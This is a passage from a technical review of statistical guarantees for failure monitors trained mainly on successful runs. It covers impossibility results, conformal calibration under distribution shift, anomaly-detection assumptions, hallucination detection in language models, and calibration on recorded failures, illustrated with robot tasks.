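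If we assume only that successes and failures never overlap, even non-uniform learning is impossible. Any finite set of successes is consistent with infinitely many pairs of success and failure distributions. To avoid misses under all of them, a learner has to flag almost everything it hasn't seen, which causes false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can keep its expected risk below p(1 − p) for all non-overlapping pairs, where p is the fraction of runs that fail. If 10% of runs fail, this limit is 9%. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a risk of 10%, so a learner can guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point.

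Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that, if the class contains a perfect detector and a learner could succeed with labelled examples of both outcomes, it could also succeed with in-distribution examples alone. Suppose each recording is a number between 0 and 1, and every failure produces the same number x, which no success ever produces. The rule "everything except x is a success" is then a perfect detector. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, since a rule can exclude one number but never two. A learner can identify x from a single labelled failure, but may never find it from successes alone, however many it collects.

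The earlier example with 2N recordings is closely related to another of Garov and Chaudhuri's results, a No Free Lunch theorem. It applies if there are arbitrarily large sets of recordings that could be divided between successes and failures in any way, and if the probabilities within each group can also vary freely. No fixed number of successes is then enough to guarantee a good detector. This directly supports the detection half, although the theorem bounds the total risk, while the 2N example fixes the false alarm rate and bounds the detection rate.

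They go on to test which further assumptions make learning possible. The table gives their results in terms of successes and failures.

| What the designers assume | Can a learner succeed eventually? | Can they know in advance how many successes are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the successes lie in a region of known maximum width |
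| They never overlap, and the probability density of one group is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the successes lie in a region of known maximum width |
| They never overlap, and the region of successes is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and successes have a probability density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The basic learner behind the positive results accepts a recording only if the recording could not be a failure under any pair of distributions that fits both the assumption and the successes so far. If the assumption is true, the learner misses no failures from the start, and more successes only reduce false alarms. The designers can measure the false alarm rate on fresh successes and stop when it is low enough.

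With a known distance τ, for instance, the learner can accept everything within τ of a recorded success. The learner may need an enormous number of successes. If each of STAC's 30 or so distances in the box task could fall into ten ranges that the learner had to cover separately, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Designers can reduce a run to a few numbers, but then successes and failures have to be far apart in those numbers.

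The smoothness assumption also separates successes from failures, though less obviously. If the density of failures can't rise abruptly and is zero wherever successes occur, there can't be many failures very close to a success, so the learner can accept a small area around each recorded success. If the density of successes is smooth instead, the learner estimates it and accepts the areas where it is high enough.

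A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a single score, this means that successes fill an interval, so no failure scores between two successes. The designers can then raise an alarm on any final score below the lowest or above the highest of the M calibration scores. If the assumption holds, this catches every failure. By the rank argument, a new success falls outside the range with probability 2/(M + 1), which is 3.9% for 50 runs. STAC's usual rule has the same false alarm rate with 50 runs but no guaranteed detection rate. However, under the new rule the monitor can't detect that a score is too low until the run ends.

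The extra guarantee comes entirely from the assumption, which may well be false. STAC missed 88% of the failures in the cloth task, so those failures scored at or below its threshold. The assumption would be true in that task only if all of them scored lower than every possible success, which calibration runs can't show.

In two dimensions, convexity is no longer enough. Suppose almost all successes lie on the edge of a disc. The learner can safely accept the polygon formed by the recorded successes, but this leaves out the parts of the disc's edge between its corners, so almost every new success triggers a false alarm. If successes have a probability density, they can't be concentrated on the edge, and the learner eventually succeeds. It could still need any number of runs, because the successes could lie in an arbitrarily thin band along the edge.

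### Recordings from new conditions without their outcomes

Researchers in domain adaptation want a classifier that works in a new setting when most of the labelled examples come from an old one. This goal is closer to the false-alarm half of the claim, because the classifier must judge examples in the new setting correctly, not just notice that the setting is new.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that has labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled examples from the new one. For a robot, the labelled examples could be recordings of familiar runs marked with their outcomes, and the unlabelled examples could be unmarked recordings of runs with a green towel. The designer of a success-only detector has much less information, since the calibration data include no failures.

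The theorems concern three assumptions. The first is that the unlabelled examples in the two settings have similar distributions. The second is that some classifier in the learner's class works well in both settings. The third, covariate shift, is that any given recording has the same chance of failure in both. The theorems show that if the distributions are not similar, or if no classifier works well in both settings, the remaining two assumptions do not guarantee success. Covariate shift helps very little by itself, even though it sounds like a strong assumption.

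Suppose, for example, that each recording is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Familiar runs all succeed and produce only even numbers, while runs under new conditions produce only odd numbers. A rule that splits the scale at one point can barely distinguish the two groups. No number occurs in both groups, so the covariate shift assumption holds automatically. Yet the learner's data would be identical whether the new runs all succeeded or all failed.

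This is the two-world argument again, except that the learner now has unlimited unlabelled recordings from the new conditions. Its error rates in the two worlds still add up to 100%, so these recordings are not enough to guarantee both a limit on false alarms under R and a useful detection rate under Q. The designers could rule out the world in which all the new runs fail if they also assumed that one cut on the scale predicts the outcomes well in both settings, because that assumption, unlike the recordings alone, links the familiar runs to the new ones.

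The theorems concern a classifier's overall error in the new setting, not a false alarm rate with a fixed limit. Like the two worlds, they support both halves of the claim by showing that no learner can do well in every case.

### Correct examples and hallucinations

Language models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations, and a detector for them can face the same shortage of negative examples as a robot monitor. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They treat the correct statements as an unknown language K (a language here is a set of statements) and assume that K belongs to a known, possibly infinite list of languages. The detector learns from examples of correct statements and must determine whether a model's output is correct.

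They prove that this task is equivalent to identifying K from the same examples. For most collections of languages, that is impossible.

The difficulty goes back to a result by E. Mark Gold from 1967. Suppose the possible languages are all finite sets of statements, together with one infinite set. A learner sees statements from K one at a time, with repeats, and has to settle on the right language after a finite number of them. Gold's argument can run like this:

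1. Show the learner one statement from the infinite set over and over. This statement may be the whole of K, so the learner must eventually guess the language that contains nothing else.
2. Add a second statement and repeat both until the learner guesses the language that contains just these two.
3. Continue in the same way until every statement in the infinite set has appeared.

The learner has now seen exactly the examples it would see if K were the infinite set, but it kept changing its guess forever and never settled on the answer. A learner that did settle on the infinite set would be wrong for one of the finite languages.

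Dana Angluin later worked out which collections of languages avoid this problem. Roughly, each language must contain a finite set of telltale statements that no smaller language inside it contains in full. Once the learner has seen them all, it can rule out that K is only a part of that language. Success criteria for robots often lack such telltale examples, because narrower criteria can fit any finite set of successful runs.

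Karbasi and colleagues show that detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages (one that can be put in a numbered list) when the learner has labelled examples of both correct and incorrect statements. If every statement eventually appears with its label, the learner can keep choosing the first language on the list that fits all the labels so far. A label will eventually contradict each wrong language listed before K. The learner needs the labelled errors to rule out languages that are too large, because correct examples can only rule out those that are too small.

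A detector that is eventually right has to accept correct statements it has never seen and reject false ones. The result applies to meeting both requirements together and doesn't rule out a detector that meets only one.

The theorems' setting also differs greatly from that of a calibrated threshold. It has no probabilities and no δ, and a detector may make any finite number of mistakes before it is permanently right, whereas a robot monitor may have to get the next run right. The labels that help in the language setting cover every kind of correct and incorrect statement, but failures recorded in a laboratory cover only some of the ways a run can turn out.

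## Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Designers who have only successful runs from familiar conditions can still get guarantees by making assumptions about runs they have not seen. To limit false alarms under R, they can assume that successes in new conditions are not too different from those in the calibration set. To limit misses under Q, they have to assume something about failures. They can't confirm any of these assumptions with the runs they have, but some are much more plausible than others.

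Most of the relevant research is about prediction intervals rather than alarms. An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. A true value outside the interval corresponds to an alarm on a successful run, so 95% coverage corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate.

### Limits on how far successes shift

Suppose the total variation distance between P and R is T. An alarm can then be more likely under R than under P by at most T, just as in the earlier limit on detecting a shift from one run:

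false alarm rate under R ≤ δ + T

Correia and Louizos (2025) prove this for conformal thresholds in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For each run, they take the probability that it stays below the threshold, averaged over calibration sets. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under P and R differ by at most T. If nine in ten new successes are just like familiar ones and the tenth could be anything, T is at most 0.1 and the false alarm rate is at most 15%.

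Designers could instead assume that R is nowhere more than B times as dense as P. Each recording then contributes at most B times as much to the false alarm rate under R as it does under P, so

false alarm rate under R ≤ Bδ

With δ = 0.05 and B = 4, the false alarm rate is at most 20%. This assumption alone can't guarantee a lower rate, because the rate can rise by the full factor of B, as it did in the earlier example with stiffer lids, where B was 10.

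The designers can get back to 5% when B = 4 by calibrating at δ = 0.0125. This takes at least 79 successful runs instead of 19, and the higher threshold catches fewer failures. In the earlier example with normal scores and N(3,1) failures, the detection rate falls from 91% to 78%.

Either formula can give the lower limit. When B is 4, T can be as high as 0.75, and then the first formula allows a false alarm rate of 80% while the second allows 20%. But if 1% of new successes involve an object that never appeared in calibration, no finite B exists and the second formula gives no limit, while T can be as low as 0.01, which gives a limit of 6% under the first. The first formula is also weak when δ is very small. With δ = 0.001 and T = 0.05, its limit is 5.1%, or 51 times the target.

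All calibration runs come from P, so they contain no information about T or B. Successful runs from R would help, but designers with enough of them could measure the false alarm rate directly and wouldn't need either formula.

The alarm depends only on the score, so T can be the distance between the two distributions of scores rather than between the two distributions of recordings. The first distance is never larger than the second and can be much smaller. For example, a monitor that ignores colour might give the same scores with a green towel as with a white one, even though every image is different.

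For an alarm with a single threshold, it is enough to limit an even smaller distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of familiar and new successes that score at or below any one value. Suppose familiar successes score only even numbers from 1 to 1,000 and new ones only odd numbers, all equally often. The total variation distance is then 1, the highest possible, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.002, so a 5% false alarm rate can rise to at most 5.2%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) develops limits of this kind for conformal prediction and gives an example in which limits based on total variation guarantee nothing, while the new ones still allow an interval with 90% coverage.

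### Reweighting the calibration runs

If the designers know how P and R differ, they can correct for the difference instead of allowing for the worst case. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more common in the new conditions.

Let x be a run's starting conditions, such as the size of the box, and let w(x) be the density of those conditions among new successes divided by their density among familiar successes. The method has three steps:

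1. Add up w for the M calibration runs and the new run.
2. Divide each run's w by this total to get its share.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest calibration score for which the calibration runs at or below it have shares adding up to at least 1 − δ. If no score is high enough, the threshold is infinite.

The proof resembles the original rank argument. Suppose we see all M + 1 runs but don't know which one is new. Under exchangeability, each run has a 1/(M + 1) chance of being the new one. After the shift, each run's chance equals its share.

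*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with two groups whose frequencies change. Similarly, suppose 80% of familiar successes involve small boxes and 20% large ones, and at a new site the proportions are reversed. Then the weight w is 0.25 for small boxes and 4 for large ones. With 50 calibration runs, 40 of them with small boxes, the weights add up to 50. A new run with a large box brings the total to 54, so the calibration runs account for only 50/54, or 92.6%, of the weight. This is less than the required 95%, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor can't raise an alarm on any run with a large box.

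Doubling the calibration set reduces the new run's share to 3.8%, and the threshold becomes finite. Weighting makes a calibration set less informative because a few runs account for most of the total weight. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. This gives about 15 for the 50 runs.

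The guarantee assumes covariate shift, which here means that successful runs with a given box size have the same distribution at both sites. If large boxes at the new site have stiffer lids, the weights are wrong, and successful runs from the old site won't show this.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test points. When they resampled the test points to create a known shift, coverage fell to 82.2%, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 17.8% instead of 10%. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

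The true ratio is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from unlabelled examples from the new conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones. If the classifier gives an example a probability c of being new, the example's weight is c/(1 − c). These estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones, with 91.0% coverage, though the data had only five input variables.

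For a robot, the designers would compare the starting conditions of all runs at both sites, including failures. If the policy is equally likely to succeed from the same starting conditions at either site, that probability cancels out of the ratio, and the designers don't need to know which of the new runs succeeded. Comparing only the successful runs at the familiar site with all runs at the new site would give the wrong weights, because the new runs would include starting conditions from which the robot usually fails.

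### Thresholds for the worst case

Often the designers don't know how conditions will change but are willing to assume that the change will be small. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, find a threshold that works for every distribution within a chosen distance of P. They measure distance by an f-divergence, a family of measures based on the density ratio r/p. One member is the chi-squared divergence, which we can define as

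D = the average under P of (r/p − 1)²

If R is at divergence D from P, a monitor with a false alarm rate of δ under P satisfies

false alarm rate under R ≤ δ + √(D·δ(1 − δ))

Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary quantile of the familiar scores at a stricter level, and that this level doesn't depend on the shape of P. For example, if the designers want a 5% false alarm rate for every R with D up to 0.1, they calibrate at about 1.35%, which takes at least 74 successful runs.

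The table compares the limits with the actual false alarm rate when scores follow N(0,1) for familiar successes and N(s,1) for new successes, and the threshold is 1.645.

| Shift s | Actual false alarm rate | Limit from total variation | Limit from chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 24.7% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 26% | 43% | 34% |
| 2 | 64% | 73% | none below 100% |

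The density ratio is unbounded in this example, so Bδ gives no limit in any row. The chi-squared limit is the tightest of the three for small shifts, but it becomes useless at a smaller shift than the total variation limit does.

It is difficult to choose how large a shift to allow. Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for sizeable subsets with poor coverage, and allow a shift large enough to restore coverage there. They call this approach well-motivated but "still heuristic". The rationale is that a threshold that works for each of several groups in the data also works for any mixture of those groups.

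A guarantee can still hold when the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar ones. If the false alarm rate is at most 5% with white towels and at most 5% with grey ones, it is at most 5% for any mixture of the two. These limits don't apply to green towels.

Even careful attempts to keep conditions the same can produce a noticeable shift. Cauchois and colleagues mention an effort to build new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. The accuracy of published classifiers fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and by more than 11% on the new ImageNet set. A designer who assumes a very small shift because the new site looks much like the laboratory may therefore be too optimistic.

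Guarding against every possible shift of a given size can also be wasteful. *Robust Validation* treats changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes alike, while *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats them separately. A robot's designers could correct for a measured change in the mix of box sizes and keep the worst-case allowance only for changes in how runs go with each size. This is more efficient, but the designers still have to choose the allowance.

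### Gradual change

Some shifts happen slowly, as when a gripper wears out. Recent successes are then a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration example a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and bound the loss of coverage without assuming exchangeability. For independent runs, the false alarm rate is at most

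δ + 2·(v₁T₁ + v₂T₂ + … + v_M T_M)

where T_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration run i and the new run, and v_i is the weight of run i divided by the sum of all the weights plus 1.

The proof compares the actual sequence of runs with the same sequence after swapping the new run with an earlier one. If the two runs have similar distributions, the swap makes little difference. The factor of 2 appears because the swap changes two positions.

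When all calibration runs come from P and the new run comes from R, this formula gives a limit of nearly δ + 2T, which is worse than the simpler limit of δ + T. The weights become useful when the T_i differ. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε per run in total variation, and the designers multiply a run's weight by λ each time a newer run arrives. The added false alarm rate is then at most 2ε/(1 − λ). With ε = 0.0005 and λ = 0.98, this limit is 5 percentage points, even though the distribution could move by 0.5 over 1,000 runs.

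A smaller λ reduces the weight of old runs faster, but leaves fewer runs to set the threshold. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is infinite if λ is below 0.95, however many successes the designers collect.

Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage against a target of 90%, and weighting recent data more heavily raised this to 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, ordinary conformal prediction reached 89.9%.

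A sudden change is harder to handle. If it happened k runs ago and all later calibration runs come from the new distribution, it adds at most λᵏ to the false alarm rate. With λ = 0.98, this bound falls below 5 percentage points after about 150 successful runs under the new conditions. Before the first such run, the bound is 100%. The guarantee depends on recording successes under the new conditions, so someone has to keep checking which runs succeeded.

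Barber and colleagues also tried to predict how the Democratic vote changed between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. They calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on 1,957 counties elsewhere. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 74.3% coverage against a target of 90%. They had no counties outside the Eastern time zone for calibration, much as Xu and colleagues had no runs with a green towel.

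### When new successes resemble no familiar ones

In the green towel experiment, every new recording contains a colour that never appears in the calibration runs, so R lies outside the support of P. As a result, none of the methods above gives a useful guarantee if the designers apply it to the recordings.

| Method | Result when R is outside the support of P |
|---|---|
| Total variation limit, δ + T | T is 1, so the limit is above 100% |
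| Density ratio limit, Bδ | No finite B exists |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Every calibration run has weight zero, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm |
| Worst case over an f-divergence | The chi-squared divergence is infinite, so no finite allowance covers the shift |
| Weights for gradual change | The limit is above 100% until successes from the new conditions enter the calibration set |

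Tibshirani and colleagues saw an early sign of this problem when they estimated weights. In about 2% of cases, one of their classifiers was certain that an example was new, which made the weight infinite. They fixed this by keeping the classifier's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The fix was harmless in their experiment because the two distributions overlapped. With green towels, it would produce a finite threshold that carries no guarantee.

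Barber and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if a new example comes from a distribution that does not resemble the training data at all. This supports the part of the claim about false alarms.

One possible assumption is that unfamiliar objects change the score only slightly. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow two kinds of change at once. Every score can move by up to an amount a, and a further share s of the runs can have any score at all. The false alarm rate is then at most

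(probability under P that the score exceeds γ − a) + s

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below δ, designers calibrate at δ − s and raise the resulting threshold by a. In the example with normal scores, suppose a = 0.5 and s = 0.02. The usual threshold of 1.645 could produce false alarms on up to 14.6% of new successes. Raising it to 2.38 restores the 5% limit but reduces the detection rate from 91% to 73%.

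This guarantee holds outside the support of P because it depends on how far scores move, and a green towel can produce a score close to a white towel's. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same approach to safe planning when an autonomous system's environment changes.

The guarantee still requires a value for a. If the score can't change by more than k for each unit of change in the recording, a limit on how much recordings change gives a limit on a. But k may be enormous for a score that depends on a large neural network, because small changes in an image can have large effects on the network's output. Someone could estimate a by running the robot with several unfamiliar towels, but they would still have to assume that the estimate holds for the next colour.

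### A known margin between failures and successes

Limiting missed failures requires a separate assumption, because none of the limits on false alarms helps with them. The simplest is that at least a fraction 1 − β of failures score above a known value m. A monitor with its threshold at m then detects at least that fraction of failures.

Successful runs no longer set the threshold here, but the designers can use them to estimate how often it produces false alarms under P. If they choose m in advance and none of 50 successful calibration runs scores above it, they can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate under P is at most 5.8%. If many successful runs score above m, the designers cannot have both the detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

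A designer can therefore use successful runs to check whether the assumption would be useful, but not whether it is true. In the cloth task, a designer might have chosen a reasonable m for STAC and found that very few successes exceeded it, but most failures would also have scored below it.

The margin is a weaker requirement than the known distance between complete recordings that Garov and Chaudhuri consider, because failures have to differ from successes in only one number. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the internal features of a suitably trained network may separate successes from failures well, which would help explain why detectors often work in practice. But that depends on what the network has learned, as with the classifier whose features barely distinguished dogs from cats.

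*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) relies on a similar assumption. The robot uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. In one task, a person controls a robot arm that plays Jenga, and the training data leave out most of the ways the tower can fall.

A world model can be badly wrong about situations it has never encountered. In a simple driving simulation, the training data contained no examples of a car entering one of two obstacles. When the model had to predict this, it showed the car jumping to a safe place. A monitor that checked only the predicted position would therefore have detected nothing unusual.

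Seo and colleagues instead train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much their predictions disagree. They subtract the randomness each network predicts in the outcome, so that a familiar situation with an unpredictable outcome does not count as disagreement. Their filter intervenes when the disagreement exceeds a conformal threshold.

The calibration guarantees only that the filter recognises most familiar situations as familiar. Some of these are failures labelled in the training data, which a separate classifier handles. Seo and colleagues use disagreement between networks as a "proxy" for unseen hazards. This is a reasonable proxy because networks trained on the same data tend to agree where they have many examples and differ elsewhere. But they can also make the same mistake, and an unfamiliar but safe situation can cause as much disagreement as a dangerous one.

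### Failures spread evenly

A different assumption concerns where failures occur rather than how high they score. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) assume that anomalies are "not concentrated". Under this assumption, the monitor should accept recordings where successes are dense and raise an alarm where they are sparse.

Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, study how to estimate such a region from samples. The aim is to find the region S that solves

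minimise μ(S) subject to P(S) ≥ 1 − δ

Here μ is a reference measure, such as ordinary volume, scaled so that the whole space has measure 1. If failures follow μ, the detection rate is 1 − μ(S), and no other monitor with the same false alarm rate can detect a larger share of them.

For example, suppose successful runs have scores that follow a standard normal distribution, and failures have scores spread evenly between −10 and 10. The smallest region containing 95% of successes is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. It covers 19.6% of the failure range, so a monitor that raises an alarm outside it catches about 80% of failures. A monitor that raises an alarm only above 1.645 has the same 5% false alarm rate but catches about 42% of failures.

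A guarantee is still possible if failures are uneven but nowhere more than C times as dense as μ. The miss rate is then at most C·μ(S), which mirrors the Bδ limit on false alarms. In the example, C = 2 guarantees a detection rate of at least 61%, and the guarantee disappears above about C = 5.1.

Successful runs can help designers estimate S, but they can't provide the reference measure μ, which Scott and Nowak assume from the start. The choice of μ matters because what counts as evenly spread depends on how the designers measure a run. Suppose successes score between 0.02 and 2, and failures between 0.02 and 20. The same successful runs are consistent with failures spread evenly over the scores, which would put 90% of failures above 2, and with failures spread evenly over the logarithms of the scores, which would put only 33% there.

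If failures are spread evenly over the possible measurements, a monitor that takes many measurements per run can detect almost all of them. Suppose successes occupied half the possible range of each of STAC's 30 distances. They would take up less than a billionth of the total volume, so a monitor that accepted only this region would miss fewer than one failure in a billion. Yet STAC missed most failures in the cloth task, partly because it uses the sum of the distances instead of the separate values, but mainly because those failures were very alike.

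The house-number pictures that misled the image models were also far from evenly spread. Assuming an even spread is a reasonable default when designers have no idea what failures look like, but it is less reasonable once they know that a policy repeats the same mistakes.

### Unlabelled runs from deployment

A robot in use soon produces many recordings that nobody has marked as successes or failures. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show how to use such data. They have one sample of normal examples and another that may contain both normal examples and anomalies. If the anomalies are failures and conditions are familiar, the second sample comes from

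U = (1 − π)·P + π·Q

where π is the unknown share of failures. Dividing the densities gives

u(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π·q(x)/p(x)

The left side increases whenever q(x)/p(x) does, so both ratios rank recordings in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by q/p gives the highest detection rate for any chosen false alarm rate. The designers can therefore train a classifier to distinguish the unlabelled runs from the successes, use its output as the score, and set the threshold so that the false alarm rate under P is δ. They don't need to know π or which runs failed.

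In *Novelty Detection*, an earlier paper on the method, Scott and Blanchard prove that it approaches the best possible detector whatever the distribution of anomalies. This doesn't contradict the detection half of the claim, because the unlabelled sample contains failures. Some runs have to fail before the method can help, and it can learn only about the kinds of failure that have already occurred.

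Even the best possible detector may be poor, and the two samples don't reveal how good it is. If A is the alarm rate on unlabelled runs and f is the false alarm rate under P, the detection rate is

(A − (1 − π)·f)/π

Suppose the monitor raises alarms on 5% of familiar successes and 14% of unlabelled runs. The detection rate then depends on how many of the unlabelled runs failed.

| Share of unlabelled runs that failed | Detection rate |
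|---|---|
| 9.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 14% |

More unlabelled data won't show which row is right, because the same mixture could contain a small share of very unusual failures or a larger share of failures that often look like successes. To determine π, the designers need a further condition, for instance that some kind of successful recording almost never occurs among failures. For those recordings, q/p is close to zero and u/p is close to 1 − π, so the lowest value of u/p gives the share of successes. That condition might be reasonable for complete recordings that end with a closed box, but it is unlikely to hold for the first five seconds of a run.

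OOD successes cause a more serious problem. If the robot also meets unfamiliar conditions, the unlabelled sample contains three groups, with shares w_P, w_R and w_Q:

u(x)/p(x) = w_P + (w_R·r(x) + w_Q·q(x))/p(x)

A high ratio now means the run is either a failure or an unfamiliar success. The classifier is not trained to distinguish them, because both appear in the unlabelled sample and neither appears among the familiar successes.

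Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs to wipe up spills, 200 of them with a green towel. At the success rates that Xu and colleagues measured for the diffusion policy, 656 runs succeed with familiar towels, 104 succeed with green ones, and 240 fail. The method treats the green-towel successes as anomalies along with the failures, so it would estimate a failure rate of 34.4% instead of 24%, even under the condition that identifies π. A classifier that recognised green towels would raise alarms on all 104 successes with them, and its false alarm rate under P could still be exactly 5%.

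Other methods use unlabelled data to estimate how far a guarantee has weakened. Correia and Louizos do this for image classifiers. They don't know a new image's correct label, but they can compute the score that each possible label would give it. The true score lies between the lowest and highest of these, which gives an upper limit on the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible values of δ. This limit can be loose. They also try a narrower range, which usually contains the true distribution of scores but isn't guaranteed to.

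Garg and colleagues (2022) explain why some assumption is unavoidable. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, they prove that estimating a classifier's accuracy in new conditions from unlabelled examples is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for those conditions. The two-world argument is a simple case, since an alarm on every run with a green towel could always be right or always be wrong.

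A limit on the failure rate makes unlabelled runs more informative. If at most a share p of runs in the new conditions fail, at least 1 − p succeed, and the false alarm rate under R is at most A/(1 − p), where A is the share of all runs that raise an alarm. With alarms on 4% of runs and at most 20% failing, the false alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever the recordings look like. But the monitor can't catch more failures than it raises alarms, so if 20% of runs fail, it catches at most a fifth of them.

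## What failure data and outcome labels add

Designers who have recorded some failures no longer have to assume what failures look like. They can calibrate on failed runs much as they do on successful ones, and so limit the miss rate. Outcome labels that arrive while the robot is in use also help, because they come from the conditions the robot actually meets.

### Calibrating on failures

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set an alarm threshold from failures alone. This is the paper that Agia's thesis cites on detection guarantees. Let β be the miss rate the designers are willing to accept. For a score that rises as a run goes wrong, the method amounts to this:

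1. Record N failed runs and note the highest score each one reaches.
2. Multiply β by N + 1 and round down to get k.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the N scores, and raise an alarm when a run reaches it.

By the rank argument, a new failure exchangeable with the recorded ones ranks in one of the lowest k positions with probability k/(N + 1), which is at most β. The monitor misses only those failures.

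The lowest miss rate that N failures can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% rate requires at least 19 failures and a 1% rate at least 99. The paper's slightly looser bound requires one more failure in each case. With fewer failures, the monitor can guarantee the target rate only by raising an alarm on every run. A monitor calibrated on too few successes has the opposite problem and never raises an alarm.

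Random extra alarms can make up for having too few recorded failures, but many are needed. Suppose the designers have only 10 failures and want a 5% miss rate. A threshold at the lowest failure score misses 1 in 11 failures, or 9.1%. To get down to 5%, the monitor would also have to raise an alarm in a randomly chosen 45% of runs, regardless of their scores. Luo and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do better, and they conjecture that the same is true of all rules.

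They tested the method on a system that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close. An existing program predicted how surrounding traffic would move, and the score depended on the predicted distance to other cars. They calibrated on 50 to 70 dangerous situations from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and on about 50 from a larger Lyft collection. Moments from the same scene resemble each other, so they used only one trajectory per scene. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within its bound and came within one or two percentage points of the target. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

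The second test used simulated grasping, where a neural network estimates whether a robot will manage to pick up and carry an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still met its target, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

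### The price in false alarms

The random score shows that calibrating on failures does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate on successes. For a given miss rate, the false-alarm rate depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are. If successes follow N(0,1) and failures follow N(3,1), a 5% miss rate requires a threshold of 3 − 1.645 = 1.355, and 8.8% of successes score above that. To hold both error rates at 5%, the means have to be 3.29 apart.

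| Mean score of failures | False alarms at a 5% miss rate | False alarms at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 0 (same as successes) | 95% | 99% |
| −1 (lower than successes) | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume the designers know both distributions exactly. With only 19 failures from N(3,1), the threshold is the lowest of their scores, which is often lower than necessary, and the average false alarm rate is about 15% instead of 8.8%.

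The bottom two rows are a good reason to collect failures. Successful runs alone would not reveal that the monitor was useless. A few dozen failures make the problem obvious before anyone relies on the monitor, so the designer can look for a better score. Some failures from the cloth task would also have exposed STAC's weakness there.

### Bounds that hold for most data sets

A detector calibrated on a particular set of failures can have a miss rate above β, just as one calibrated on a particular set of successes can have a false alarm rate above δ. With 19 failures and β = 0.05, the miss rate exceeds β 38% of the time. In Luo and colleagues' tests on the Lyft data, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points between splits, more than half the 6% target. They report this as a variance of 0.0014 and say that the miss rate varied little. Part of the spread probably comes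 from small test sets.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, regard this as the main weakness of the conformal approach. They use PAC-Bayes theory instead, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They train a probability distribution over neural networks, each of which predicts failure from camera images. With probability at least 1 − c over training sets of N environments,

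expected error ≤ training error + √((K + ln(2√N/c)) / (2N))

Here K measures how far training has moved the distribution from the one chosen beforehand. The last term is small only when N, the number of environments, is large. With c = 0.01, it would add about 20 percentage points for 100 environments and 2.2 for 10,000, even if K were zero.

A bound on total error is of little use when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which 12.5% of runs fail and the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure. They therefore prove a second version of the bound that limits misses and false alarms separately.

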